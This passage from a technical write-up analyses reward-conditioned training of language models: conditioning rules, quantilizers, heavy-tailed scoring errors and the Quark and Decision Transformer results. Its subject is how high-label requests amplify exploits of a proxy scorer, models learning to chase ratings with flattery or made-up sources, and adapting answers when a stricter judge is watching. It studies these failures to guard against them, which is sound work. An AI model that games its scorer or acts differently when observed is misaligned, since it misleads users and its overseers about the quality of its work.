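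3. Put this expression for s(y) into J(π). The p(y) terms cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π\*(y)].
4. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. Z doesn't depend on π. The best possible π is therefore π\*.

A reward-conditioned model can sample from π\* without reinforcement learning. Let p(s) be the share of base outputs that score s. The developer draws a score s with probability p(s) exp(s/β) / Z and requests it. If the scorer always gives the same text the same score, the probability that an ideal model then writes a given output y with that score is p(y) / p(s). Multiplying the two probabilities cancels p(s) and leaves p(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z, which is π\*(y).

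The last column of the table therefore also shows what reinforcement learning would ideally produce with β = 1. Halving β would raise the share of the answer that scored 10 from 32% to 99.9%. With no penalty, the model would write only that answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

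To use the exponential rule, the developer needs to know p(s) for each prompt. The model can provide this only if it was trained to predict its labels, so leaving the labels out of the training loss makes the rule unavailable.

Requesting a single label is also equivalent to a form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. The conditioning rule multiplies the base probability of an output by p(r | x, y), its chance of earning the label. This factor equals exp(log p(r | x, y)), so the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise interprets the reward as a log likelihood in a Bayesian update. A log probability can never exceed zero, so the reward cannot rise further once an output is certain to earn the label, whereas a raw score has no such limit. The choice between conditioning and KL-penalised reinforcement learning is therefore partly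 a choice of reward function, and a developer could get some of the caution of requesting a single label by capping the reward in reinforcement learning.

These equivalences describe ideal end points, which real training can miss in different ways. Conditional training uses recorded examples, so it mainly penalises a model for missing outputs that the target contains, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples, so it mainly penalises outputs that are unlikely under the target. Developers also often stop reinforcement learning before it converges. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. It cites experiments from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in which the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance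 but not the true reward.

### Asking for more than the data contains

With a numeric label, a developer can request a score higher than any in the training data. The conditioning rule is undefined for such a score, because it divides by the share of the data that has the requested label, which is zero. The training loss only measures predictions under labels that occurred in the data, so two models with the same loss could respond to the request in completely different ways.

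If the requested score is higher than any in the training data, one model might treat it as the top label. Another might write worse text because the input is unfamiliar. A third might continue the trend it learned from lower scores and write something better than anything in the data.

The form of the label affects which of these is likely. With special tokens, no one can request a score above the training range, because no token exists above the top one. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a post that introduces software for training GPT-2 and similar models this way, uses a linear function to turn the score into a vector the same size as a token's embedding, for example 1,024 numbers. Moving from a score of 1 to a score of 2 then shifts the vector by the same amount, in the same direction, as moving from 0 to 1. The rest of the network was not trained on the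 resulting vector, but the vector lies on the same line as those it was trained on. The post expresses hope that a model trained on scores up to 1 might do better when asked for 2, but leaves this as a question and gives no results.

According to Marks, Chen and colleagues found that on some tasks, requesting a higher return than any in the training data made the Decision Transformer play better than any recorded attempt, within limits. Marks expects that on nearly every task, the agent can't improve past a certain level without exploring new strategies.

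Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such requests sometimes work because, if the model is simple and the task has a regular structure, attempts with low returns also carry information about how to get high ones. But their guarantees only cover returns that occur in the data and weaken as the requested return becomes rarer.

For text, the effect of requesting a reward above the training range depends largely on which qualities increased with reward in the training data. A model can write answers that are longer or more polite than any it was trained on, but it can't make a correct answer more correct. If the highest-reward answers in training were both more accurate and longer, requesting a reward above the range might only make the answers longer. Until someone shows that such requests improve language models' answers, developers should treat them as experiments.

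### When a high score was luck

Requesting a reward within the range of the training data can also fail. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows why with a gambling game that has three actions. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. The training data contains each action equally often, so a third of the examples that pay 1 come from the second action, and a model that learns these proportions will choose it a third of the time when asked for a reward of 1.

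A developer who wants a reward of 1 would naturally request it. Of the recorded attempts that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble and won. The losing gambles are in the data too, but under other labels. When 1 is requested, the model copies the proportions among the attempts that earned 1, so it gambles a third of the time. A gamble earns −2.5 on average, so the model's average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

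Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. An ideally trained model reliably achieves a requested outcome only if the outcome gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. The gambling game fails this condition because if an attempt earned 1, any gamble in it must have paid off.

Their remedy, called ESPER, first uses a neural network to sort the recorded attempts into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return instead of its own return, and trains the model on these labels. In the gambling game, each group would ideally contain all the attempts that took the same action, so the losing gambles would lower the label on the winning ones.

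The researchers compared the best performance of each method over three runs, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible average.

| Task | Conditioned on actual return | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

CQL is a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. It did worse than plain conditioning at Connect Four, so luck doesn't always outweigh the advantages of conditioning.

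Writing text for a fixed scorer avoids the problem, because only the model's choices affect the text and its score. If an answer in the data received a high label, the same answer to the same prompt would receive it again, even if the score is wrong.

Luck affects the score again when the outcome depends on something outside the text. Suppose a coding agent sometimes skips the backup before changing a database. Skipping it lets the agent finish sooner and get a higher score when nothing goes wrong, but leads to a very low score when something does. A request for the highest score then selects the attempts that skipped the backup and were lucky. Chance also affects tasks that involve dealing with people, and Paster and colleagues name conversation as an example.

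Noisy ratings also make the reward depend partly on luck, even if the model only writes text. Suppose every rater gives answer A a 4 out of 5, while half the raters give answer B a 5 and the other half give it a 1. A has the higher average (4 versus 3), but a request for 5 produces only B. Raters often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite two projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

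The exponential rule has the same weakness. With noisy scores, it weights each output by the average of exp(s/β), which favors outputs whose scores vary more. With β = 1 and equal base probabilities, it would choose B 58% of the time, while reinforcement learning on the average scores would choose B 27% of the time, so the two are no longer equivalent. In a comment on Marks's post, Korbak described a related optimism bias, in which the agent acts as if it will always be lucky.

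The simplest way to reduce luck in text labels is to collect several ratings of each answer, or run the same plan several times, and use the mean as the label. A reward model trained on many people's ratings already does some of this averaging. A language model used as a judge may need several runs if its verdict on the same answer varies.

### When requesting a return finds the best behaviour

Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on how far an ideally trained model can fall short of a request. For a task of H steps, each paying between 0 and 1,

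requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

Here ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α is the share of recorded attempts that earned the requested return, measured at the starting point where that share is smallest. The developer must also subtract each reward from the requested return as it arrives.

In a task with ten steps, where ε is 0.001 and 5% of attempts earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 2.2 out of a possible 10. If only 0.5% of attempts earned it, the formula gives 20.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. The same small amount of randomness therefore weakens the guarantee far more when the requested return is rare.

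If nothing is random, the shortfall is zero for any return that occurs in the data from every starting point. The model then behaves optimally when the developer requests the best return that the task allows. But when a fixed rule scores the text, the best achievable score differs between prompts, and the developer usually doesn't know it. A request for 9 on every prompt would be too low where answers can reach 10 and impossible to meet where the limit is 7.

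Changing the request can't always make up for poor data. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the only possible returns are 0 and 1. A good action might succeed 99% of the time but make up 1% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. A model asked for a return of 1 then takes each action half the time, for an average of about 0.5. Always taking the good action would average 0.99, but the developer can't ask for a higher return because 1 is already the maximum.

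Long tasks can go wrong even without randomness. The researchers describe a task that amounts to choosing between two rooms and then pressing buttons. In room A, each correct press earns 1, but the recorded agents pressed correctly only a tenth of the time. In room B, each correct press earns 0.5, and the agents pressed correctly half the time. Reaching a total of k takes k correct presses in room A, with probability 0.1^k, or 2k in room B, with probability 0.25^k. The higher the total the developer requests, the more likely the model is to choose room B, the worse room, with odds of 2.5 to 1 for a total of 1 and nearly 100 to 1 for a total of 5. Only a request for more than room B can give leads the model to room A. With 20 steps, at most one recorded attempt in ten billion would reach such a total.

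Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that return-conditioned models can't in general combine the good opening of one recorded attempt with the good ending of another, even if nothing is random and the data contains every action in every situation. They also describe tasks where conditioning has the advantage, provided the data includes the best behaviour. In those tasks, a small network of constant size can represent the best policy, while a standard reward-predicting method needs a network that grows with the number of situations.

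Limited data is another reason to avoid requesting very rare labels. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a bound in which the error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many examples. The error is also inversely proportional to the share of the data with the requested return. Requesting a higher return may elicit better behaviour, but the model will have learned that behaviour less well.

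### Requesting several attributes at once

A single score combines qualities that a developer may want to set separately, such as accuracy, length and humour. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed *SteerLM* to let users set them separately. They trained one model to predict human ratings on attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, and used it to label a larger set of conversations. They then trained a language model to write each answer after a line listing that answer's attributes and ratings. At deployment, a user can request high quality and no toxicity by putting those ratings in the line. NVIDIA released SteerLM models built on Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

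*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the scores from several reward models into the prompt. The user states how much each attribute matters, and the method converts these preferences into the scores to request, so the user doesn't have to guess which combinations of scores the model can achieve.

Some combinations of labels are rare because the attributes conflict. Suppose that a fifth of the training answers have the top label for completeness and a fifth have the top label for brevity. If the two were unrelated, 40 answers in every 1,000 would have both. But complete answers tend to be long, so the real number might be 4, and those 4 probably answer easy questions, such as what a country's capital is. A developer who requests both labels for a hard question is therefore using a combination with hardly any similar training examples. As with a score above the training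 range, the developer can't predict much about the model's answer from the loss. The model may follow one label and ignore the other, or write a short answer that only sounds complete.

Conditioning also has no built-in way to trade one attribute for another. The model uses both labels as descriptions of the text it is about to write, so it doesn't compare a small loss of brevity with a large gain in completeness. The developer has to make that trade-off when choosing the label values. The highest value may not be desirable for every attribute, since few users want the longest possible answer.

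### Picking a label on held-out data

The theory can rule out some requests, but it can't predict which of the rest will work best for a particular model. A developer can find out by testing them on prompts not used in training.

1. Collect prompts that resemble the ones the model will face, sort them by type of task, and split them into a selection set and a final test set.
2. Count how often each label, or each combination of labels, occurs in the training data for each type of task. Set aside the ones that hardly occur. If the labels are numbers, keep one request above the range as an experiment.
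3. Generate several outputs per prompt under each remaining label, and also with no label. Run the same prefixes through a model that never trained on labels, for comparison.
4. Rate the outputs with an independent measure, a test of quality that played no part in producing the labels. For tasks that involve tools, people or noisy raters, repeat each run, and compare the average and worst results. The best result may only show which label gambles most.
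5. Compare the requested scores with the scores that the original scorer gives the outputs. If the scores stop rising as the requests go up, the model is probably ignoring the difference between the labels. If they fall, the request has gone beyond what the model learned.
6. Among the labels whose quality is too close to separate, choose the one that covers the largest share of the data. It moves the model least from its base distribution, and the model has seen the most examples of it.
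7. Run the chosen label once on the final test set, and report that result instead of the winning score on the selection set.

The right label to request may differ between types of task, as it did for Cui and colleagues, so a developer whose model writes both code and prose may need to choose a label for each.

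## What a high label selects for when the score is a proxy

Exploits can be rare in the training data and still make up most of what a model writes under a high label. Take an invented case in which 0.5% of a model's base outputs are exploits. The scorer gives exploits the top label 90% of the time and honest outputs the top label 5% of the time. By the conditioning rule, a request for the top label produces exploits with probability

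(0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.0045 / 0.05425 ≈ 8.3%.

Now take a prompt so hard that honest outputs earn the top label only 0.1% of the time, while exploits earn it as often as before. The probability becomes

0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.995 × 0.001) = 0.0045 / 0.005495 ≈ 82%.

Exploits dominate the high-label outputs on the hard prompt because honest outputs there almost never get the high label. The exploits are no more common in the base distribution than on an easier prompt, and no more likely to get a high score.

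Requesting the top label may still be worthwhile on the easier prompt. Suppose that 60% of all honest outputs there are good, and that 80% of honest outputs with the top label are good. Requesting the label then raises the share of good outputs from about 60% to 73%, even with exploits included. Now suppose that only 20% of all honest outputs on the hard prompt are good, but that the figure for honest outputs with the top label is still 80%. Requesting the label then lowers the share of good outputs from about 20% to 14%.

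The developer supplied the same label both times, but it covered 5.4% of the base outputs on the first prompt and 0.55% on the second. A single cut-off for the whole corpus is therefore far more selective on hard prompts, and an overall average can hide the effect. If one prompt in twenty is hard, exploits make up 12% of all outputs, and a third of those exploits come from the hard prompts.

A developer can avoid this by ranking answers to the same prompt against each other and giving the top label to the best 5%. On the hard prompt, exploits would then make up 9% to 10% of the outputs under that label. But most of the other outputs under it would be mediocre, because hardly any honest answer to that prompt met the original standard.

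### How far a request can multiply exploits

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring fraction of outputs, as an alternative to maximisers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

By the conditioning rule, a label that covers a fraction q of the base outputs can multiply an output's probability by at most 1 / q. For a type of output with base probability p, this means

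probability of the type under the request ≤ p / q.

In the first case above, the bound is 0.005 / 0.05425, or 9.2%, and the actual figure is 8.3%. On the hard prompt, the bound is 91% and the actual figure is 82%. Both actual figures are nine tenths of the bound because exploits receive the label nine times in ten. To keep this type of exploit below 10% of outputs, the developer must request a label that covers at least 5% of the base outputs for that prompt. Once q is as small as p, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the share of exploits.

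The bound also limits how much quality can fall. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden part that the scorer misses. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the base outputs k points on average, then

average true performance ≥ average proxy score − k / q.

Suppose k is 0.2 points and the scores run as follows.

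| Fraction requested | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Top half | 6 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Top tenth | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Top fiftieth | 9 | 10 | −1 |

The proxy score keeps rising down the table, but the guarantee is best at the top tenth. *When to use quantilization*, a blog post on the same theory, points out that if the proxy score hardly varies, it is best to imitate the base distribution, since moving away from it risks a loss for little gain.

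### Where the bound gives little protection

The guarantee assumes that the scorer never underrates an output. If it does, selection may remove something valuable. Suppose a few medical answers contain a warning that could save a patient's life, and the scorer marks them down for being discouraging. A request for high scores would make these answers rarer. Carey proves that when the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

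Rare outputs can also be so harmful that a modest increase in their probability matters. If an output has a base probability of one in a million and does a million points of harm, its average harm is one point per reply. A request for the top 1% can make the output 100 times as likely, which raises the average harm to 100 points per reply. The probability would still be only one in 10,000, so a test on 1,000 prompts would probably miss it.

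Imperfect learning also weakens the bound. The bound describes a model that follows the conditioning rule exactly, while a real model estimates the base distribution from examples and may give some probability to outputs that never appeared in them. Russo shows that, for text, a trained model's success rate differs from an ideal conditioned model's by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss on a whole successful output. If Δ is 0.02, the success rate can be off by up to 10 percentage points, and by the same reasoning exploits can be up to 10 points more common. For a 500-token answer, a Δ of 0.02 is an excess loss of only 0.00004 per token, which is a very demanding standard.

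Long chains of actions weaken the guarantee further, because each request can multiply the probabilities again. Suppose an exploit takes three replies in a row, each with a 1% base chance given the ones before it, so the whole chain happens once in a million conversations. If the developer requests the top 5% before each reply, each step can become 20 times more likely, and the chance of the whole chain can rise to 0.8%. If the developer instead labels whole conversations and requests the top 5% once, the chain can happen in at most one in 50,000 conversations. Similarly, putting a "good" label before every sentence or line of code gives a much looser guarantee for a long text than using a single label.

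Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximising the proxy goes wrong. In Mountain Car, the designer wants a car to reach the finish line but rewards it for being further to the right. In Hopper, a robot should hop forward but earns reward for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. People supplied 901 recordings of play for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. The quantilizers learned by imitating the recordings with the best proxy scores, much as a model does when a developer filters its training data.

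The reinforcement learning agents earned high proxy scores on all three tasks but did badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them each time. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of Hopper recordings also did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, so the results don't follow it closely. They support the claim that selecting from human behaviour is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but they give less reason to expect it to beat imitation.

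### Setting the fraction by the scorer's reliability

A developer can choose q by measuring the scorer's error. If the average size of that error on base outputs is e, the bound implies that the average error on the requested outputs is at most e / q. For example, if an independent measure shows an average error of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the developer can tolerate an average error of 2, then q should be at least 0.3 / 2, or 15%. A scorer with half the error would let the developer request a higher score, with q as low as 7.5%.

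If the developer knows only the scorer's average error, sampling from the top fraction gives the best guarantee. A developer who also knows where the scorer is unreliable can do better, for example by excluding the very highest scores if they are mostly mistakes. A numeric label makes this possible because the developer can request a range of scores with both an upper and a lower limit.

The error is hard to measure. If exploits make up 0.5% of ordinary outputs, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. Even if each exploit's score is nine points too high, exploits add only 0.045 to the average error, which is easy to overlook. On the hard prompt above, they would make up 82% of requested outputs and add more than seven points. The developer therefore needs to measure the error on hard prompts separately and should check high-scoring outputs in particular. A larger q makes the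 model safer but less capable, so developers also face commercial pressure to lower q to improve benchmark scores.

### When scoring errors can be extreme

An average error also hides how large the worst errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can decide whether a very selective request works. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy score as

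U = V + X,

where V is the intended quality and X is the scoring error, and ask what happens to the average of V among outputs with U above a threshold t as t rises.

Whether selecting for higher proxy scores improves quality depends on how quickly extreme errors in the score become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls at least as fast as some exponential curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed, unrelated to quality, and more prone to extremes than quality is, then under slightly stronger technical conditions, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the base average as the score threshold rises, even though their scores are very high. If the errors are unrelated to quality and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper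 limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

Suppose one output in a billion is six points better than average, while one in a thousand is scored six points too high. Nearly every output that scores six points above average then does so because of a scoring error. Since errors are as likely on poor outputs as on good ones, these outputs are of ordinary quality.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base distribution, by producing outputs with extreme errors slightly more often. They suggest preventing this by capping the reward, which limits how much an extreme error can raise the score. Capping doesn't help a developer who requests everything above a threshold, because the same outputs still pass it. To change which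 outputs are selected, the developer has to lower the threshold or set an upper limit on the requested score.

These results concern a threshold that keeps rising, and a top label with a fixed cut-off is much less extreme. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion, and neither had obviously heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores were approximately normal for 16,000 texts by a chat model, but their distribution was more ambiguous for 30,000 strings of random tokens.

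They also searched for token sequences that would get very high scores from Starling. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but it was so improbable that including it in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Conditioning can raise the score far more for the same divergence. A request that covers a fraction q of the outputs produces a divergence of log(1/q), so 13.35 units is enough to request roughly the best output in 630,000. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences and could have missed worse ones.

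Light-tailed errors do not ensure that high scores select for high quality if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is normally distributed and scoring errors occur only in outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But their spread is twice that of quality, so most very high scores go to ordinary outputs with large positive errors. However high the threshold, the average quality of the selected outputs stays in the ordinary range. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found that quality fell as optimisation increased.

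Real reward models make errors that depend on what a text contains. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of a public ranking. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others.

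Most of the extreme scores made sense. One small model scored "love" near the top and "killers" near the bottom, at −9.31. But "pathologist" scored almost as low, at −9.25. Scores differed substantially between models, even those from the same developer, and the models overvalued common words. They also systematically gave low scores to references to identity groups, such as "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused this, presumably because such words often appear in hateful text.

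One-word answers are unusual, and the score of a longer text depends on much more than its individual words, but the researchers found similar biases in longer sequences that they optimised. If these biases carry over to ordinary answers, requesting the top label would favour common words and avoid mentions of certain groups, whether or not that made the answer better. Switching to another reward model would also change what the label means, even if both models ranked equally well on benchmarks.

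### How a proxy changes the gain

Russo's guarantee that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate applies to whatever the label records. If the label records "the scorer approved", exact conditioning can lower intended quality even though it can't lower the approval rate. Russo gives an exact formula for the difference in terms of two quantities.

The advantage of an option is the chance of success after choosing it minus the average chance of success over the base distribution. If outputs succeed 50% of the time on average, an opening sentence that leads to success 60% of the time has an advantage of 10 percentage points.

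The action-influence measures how much the choice between options matters. It is the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their mean, with each option weighted by how often the base distribution chooses it. It is zero if every option succeeds equally often. When a developer conditions on success, the relative improvement in the success rate exactly equals the action-influence.

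Now compare conditioning on the proxy with conditioning on the true objective. At any point where the model makes a choice,

true gain using the proxy / true gain using the true objective = √(proxy action-influence / true action-influence) × correlation,

where the correlation is between the options' proxy advantages and their true advantages. Suppose the proxy action-influence is four times the true one and the correlation is 0.3. The ratio is √4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so conditioning on the proxy achieves 60% of the gain available from the true objective. With a correlation of 0.6, it would achieve 120%. A proxy can therefore be better than the real thing if it separates the options more sharply. If the correlation is negative, the same sharpness makes the damage greater.

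Raising the cut-off for a label usually makes the proxy more precise at first, but may then lower its correlation with the true goal. Russo shows this with a gambling game in which players choose among 100 options. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, but each payment is usually close to either 0 or 1. The remaining option pays 0.9 on average and rarely pays much more or less. The base distribution chooses all 100 equally often, and the label records whether a payment exceeded a threshold.

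The effect is easy to calculate if all 99 volatile options have the same typical shape (in Russo's version they vary somewhat). With a threshold of 0.8, the good option succeeds 92% of the time and the others about 30%, so conditioning raises the good option's share from 1% to 3%. That gives more than twice the improvement of a label that reflects the average payment. With a threshold of 0.99, the good option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile ones about 6%, so the good option's share falls to 0.24% and the model does worse than it did without a label.

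Luck causes the failure in this game, as in the earlier gambling examples. In text, scoring errors can have the same effect if they make the scores of some families of answers vary widely.

Russo also argues that conditioning fails visibly, because when it can't help, it barely changes the model. This is reassuring only if the label records true success. In the invented case at the start, the proxy action-influence for the choice between honest outputs and exploits is 1.2 on the first prompt and 133 on the hard prompt. The model therefore moves furthest from its base distribution on the prompt where the exploits take over. A developer could look for exploits by measuring how far the outputs move on each type of prompt and inspecting the outputs on the types where they move most.

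### Three things a model may learn from the label

So far, the calculations have treated the label as a record of what the scorer did. A trained model may give it a different meaning, and at least three would fit most of the training data:

- The text is good.
- This scorer would rate the text highly.
- The writer of the text is trying to get a high rating.

If a question concerns a popular false belief that the scorer marks as correct, a model that learned the first meaning would correct the mistake, while one that learned the second would repeat it. A model that learned the third might also repeat it, and add flattery or unfounded confidence. On questions where the scorer is reliable, all three models could give the same answer, so good results there wouldn't show which meaning a model had learned.

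With unlimited data, the model learns the second meaning, because it best predicts the text wherever the scorer was wrong. With limited data, the model might learn the first meaning instead if the scorer's errors are rare and pretraining has already given it a general notion of good writing. Learning the label imperfectly would then be an advantage, because the model would produce fewer exploits than the conditioning rule predicts.

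The third meaning requires examples of people or systems trying to get a high rating. Ordinary web text contains some, such as pages written to rank highly in search results. This meaning would worry safety researchers most, because a model that imitates a writer seeking ratings might use exploits that never appeared in the training data. The bound p / q would not limit these exploits, since it assumes that a type of output with zero base probability stays at zero.

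*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of text from the world and raises a related problem. If a developer asks for work more capable than any human's, the most likely author may be an AI system. The model would then predict what that system would write, which could reflect any harmful aims the system had. This argument is theoretical, and it applies more strongly to extreme requests than to a label that covers the best tenth of human writing.

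Most evidence of language models exploiting their scorers comes from reinforcement learning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes experiments by Farquhar and colleagues from the same year, in which agents could earn reward through exploits that take several steps. One of the experiments used a programming task where the agent works from tests. Agents avoided the exploits when training ignored outcomes beyond a short horizon and relied on approval of each step. Conditional training doesn't reward an agent for discovering such a strategy, but if a developer gave high labels to transcripts of agents that had discovered one, a conditioned model would learn to reproduce it.

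An experiment could separate the three meanings in conditioned models. The developer would plant a known flaw in the scorer, such as a bonus for answers that cite a source, even a made-up one. After training, the developer would request the top label with and without a notice in the prompt that a different scorer, which checks every source, will judge the answer. A model that had learned "the text is good" should write much the same answer either way. If the invented sources disappeared only when the notice was there, that would suggest the model was adapting its answers to the scorer. The experiment should also include questions on subjects where the flaw never affected the training labels, to see whether the model extends the exploit to new material.

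### Is conditioning safer than maximising reward?

One argument for conditioning is that human examples can contain values missing from the score, as *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* points out. If people doing a task never knock over the vases, a model that imitates the high-scoring examples is unlikely to knock them over, even if the score doesn't account for vases. Because the model learns from recordings, it doesn't have to try dangerous actions during training to find out that they are dangerous. It is also less likely to invent new behaviour, including deception or resistance to being switched off.

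Russo's analysis supports part of this. Conditioning on success is equivalent to finding the largest improvement within a limit on how far the model moves, using a measure of movement that penalises rare outputs especially heavily. An output with base probability δ can rise to roughly √δ under a fixed limit of this type, and to roughly 1 / log(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit. For a base probability of one in a million, these are about 0.1% and 7%, ignoring constant factors. But in conditioning the limit varies by prompt, because it equals the action-influence, which was a hundred times larger on the hard prompt than on the easy one.

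This matters when comparing conditioning with reinforcement learning as developers use it, with a KL penalty. Suppose the reward in the invented case is 1 for the top label and 0 otherwise. If we treat honest outputs and exploits as two options, the average reward of each is its chance of earning the top label. The formula for KL-penalised reinforcement learning then gives the following shares of exploits.

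| Method | First prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Request the top label | 8.3% | 82% |
| Request the best 5% of answers to the prompt | about 8% | 9% to 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | 26% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 96% | 98% |
| Maximise the reward | 100% | 100% |

Both requests are much safer than maximising. But reinforcement learning with a moderate penalty produces fewer exploits on the hard prompt than a request for the top label, because its result depends on the difference between the two rewards, while conditioning depends on their ratio. The difference is about the same on both prompts, but the ratio rises from 18 to 900. A strong penalty is safer still, though it does less to improve the honest outputs. Conditioning is therefore safer than a weakly penalised maximiser, but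 not safer in general. Its main advantage over a well-penalised maximiser is that the developer can set the selected fraction directly, provided the labels rank answers to the same prompt.

The vase argument works only if the unwanted behaviour is rare in the high-scoring examples. A harmful output may also differ very little from a good one. For example, a program that only recognises the test cases can share most of its code with one that solves the problem, so a model can write it without moving far from human examples. Unfamiliar prompts could also lead to unfamiliar behaviour. The blog post replies that GPT-3 tended to continue nonsense prompts with normal-looking text, and offers this as weak evidence that generative models behave predictably outside their training data. It also acknowledges that conditioning doesn't rule out a model that has developed aims of its own and hides them.

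*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that limiting how strongly an agent optimises restricts all of its planning, and so reduces performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. This objection is strong if the developer uses a single cautious fraction for every task, but weaker if the developer adjusts the fraction to the scorer's measured reliability. Where software can check an answer completely, as with a formal proof, exploits are scarce and the developer can safely ask for an output from the top thousandth. Performance then suffers mainly on tasks that are hard to score, where maximising the score is also most likely to go wrong.

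## Repeating the cycle on the model's own outputs

A model trained once on a fixed set of texts can do little better than the best of them. Requesting a high label makes the best answers more common, but it can't bring out a solution that no text in the data contains. Developers therefore often have the model write new texts and train it again on those.

1. Request a high label on each training prompt and let the model write.
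2. Score the new outputs.
3. Label each output with the score it received, even if the developer requested a different one.
4. Add the outputs to the training data, or swap them for older data, and train again.
5. Return to the first step.

Sampling is partly random, so some outputs may score higher than anything in the old data, and these become new examples of the top label. Scoring is essential because, as Korbak pointed out in a comment on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a model trained on its own unscored samples should not change on average.

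*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) added this loop to the Decision Transformer. The agent starts with a store of the best recorded attempts. It then plays one episode at a time, with a requested return twice an expert's. Each new episode replaces the oldest one in the store, so the agent's own attempts gradually replace the original data (*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, 2024). On a simulated hopping robot with mediocre starting data, 200,000 steps of practice raised the average score from 67 to 98. On the other seven movement tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 7.9. Without the relabelling in step 3, the hopping robot soon stopped improving.

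Zheng and colleagues also tried requesting a percentile of past returns, the rule that Marks prefers on safety grounds, but it performed worse than the fixed, very high request. Repeating the cycle also reduced the request's effect on behaviour. Before practice, the hopping robot's return rose with the request until the request reached about 0.85 on the researchers' scale. After practice, the return levelled off once the request reached about 0.1, so nearly every request produced the same behaviour. If language models respond the same way, a developer who discovers exploits after several rounds may not be able to avoid them by requesting a lower score.

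### Quark

Lu and colleagues brought the full loop to language models with Quark. Their scorer rates one or more outputs for each training prompt, and the scored texts go into a pool. The method sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal bands, five in most experiments, each with its own reward token. The model trains on texts from every band, each labelled with its band's token, and then writes new texts under the top token. The method adds these to the pool and sorts the whole pool again. The labels are relative, so a text in the top band in the first round may be in a middle band later. Training also includes a KL penalty against the original model.

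The researchers used versions of GPT-2. For toxicity and sentiment, they compared Quark with PPO.

| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of 25 outputs is toxic | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, on story-writing prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
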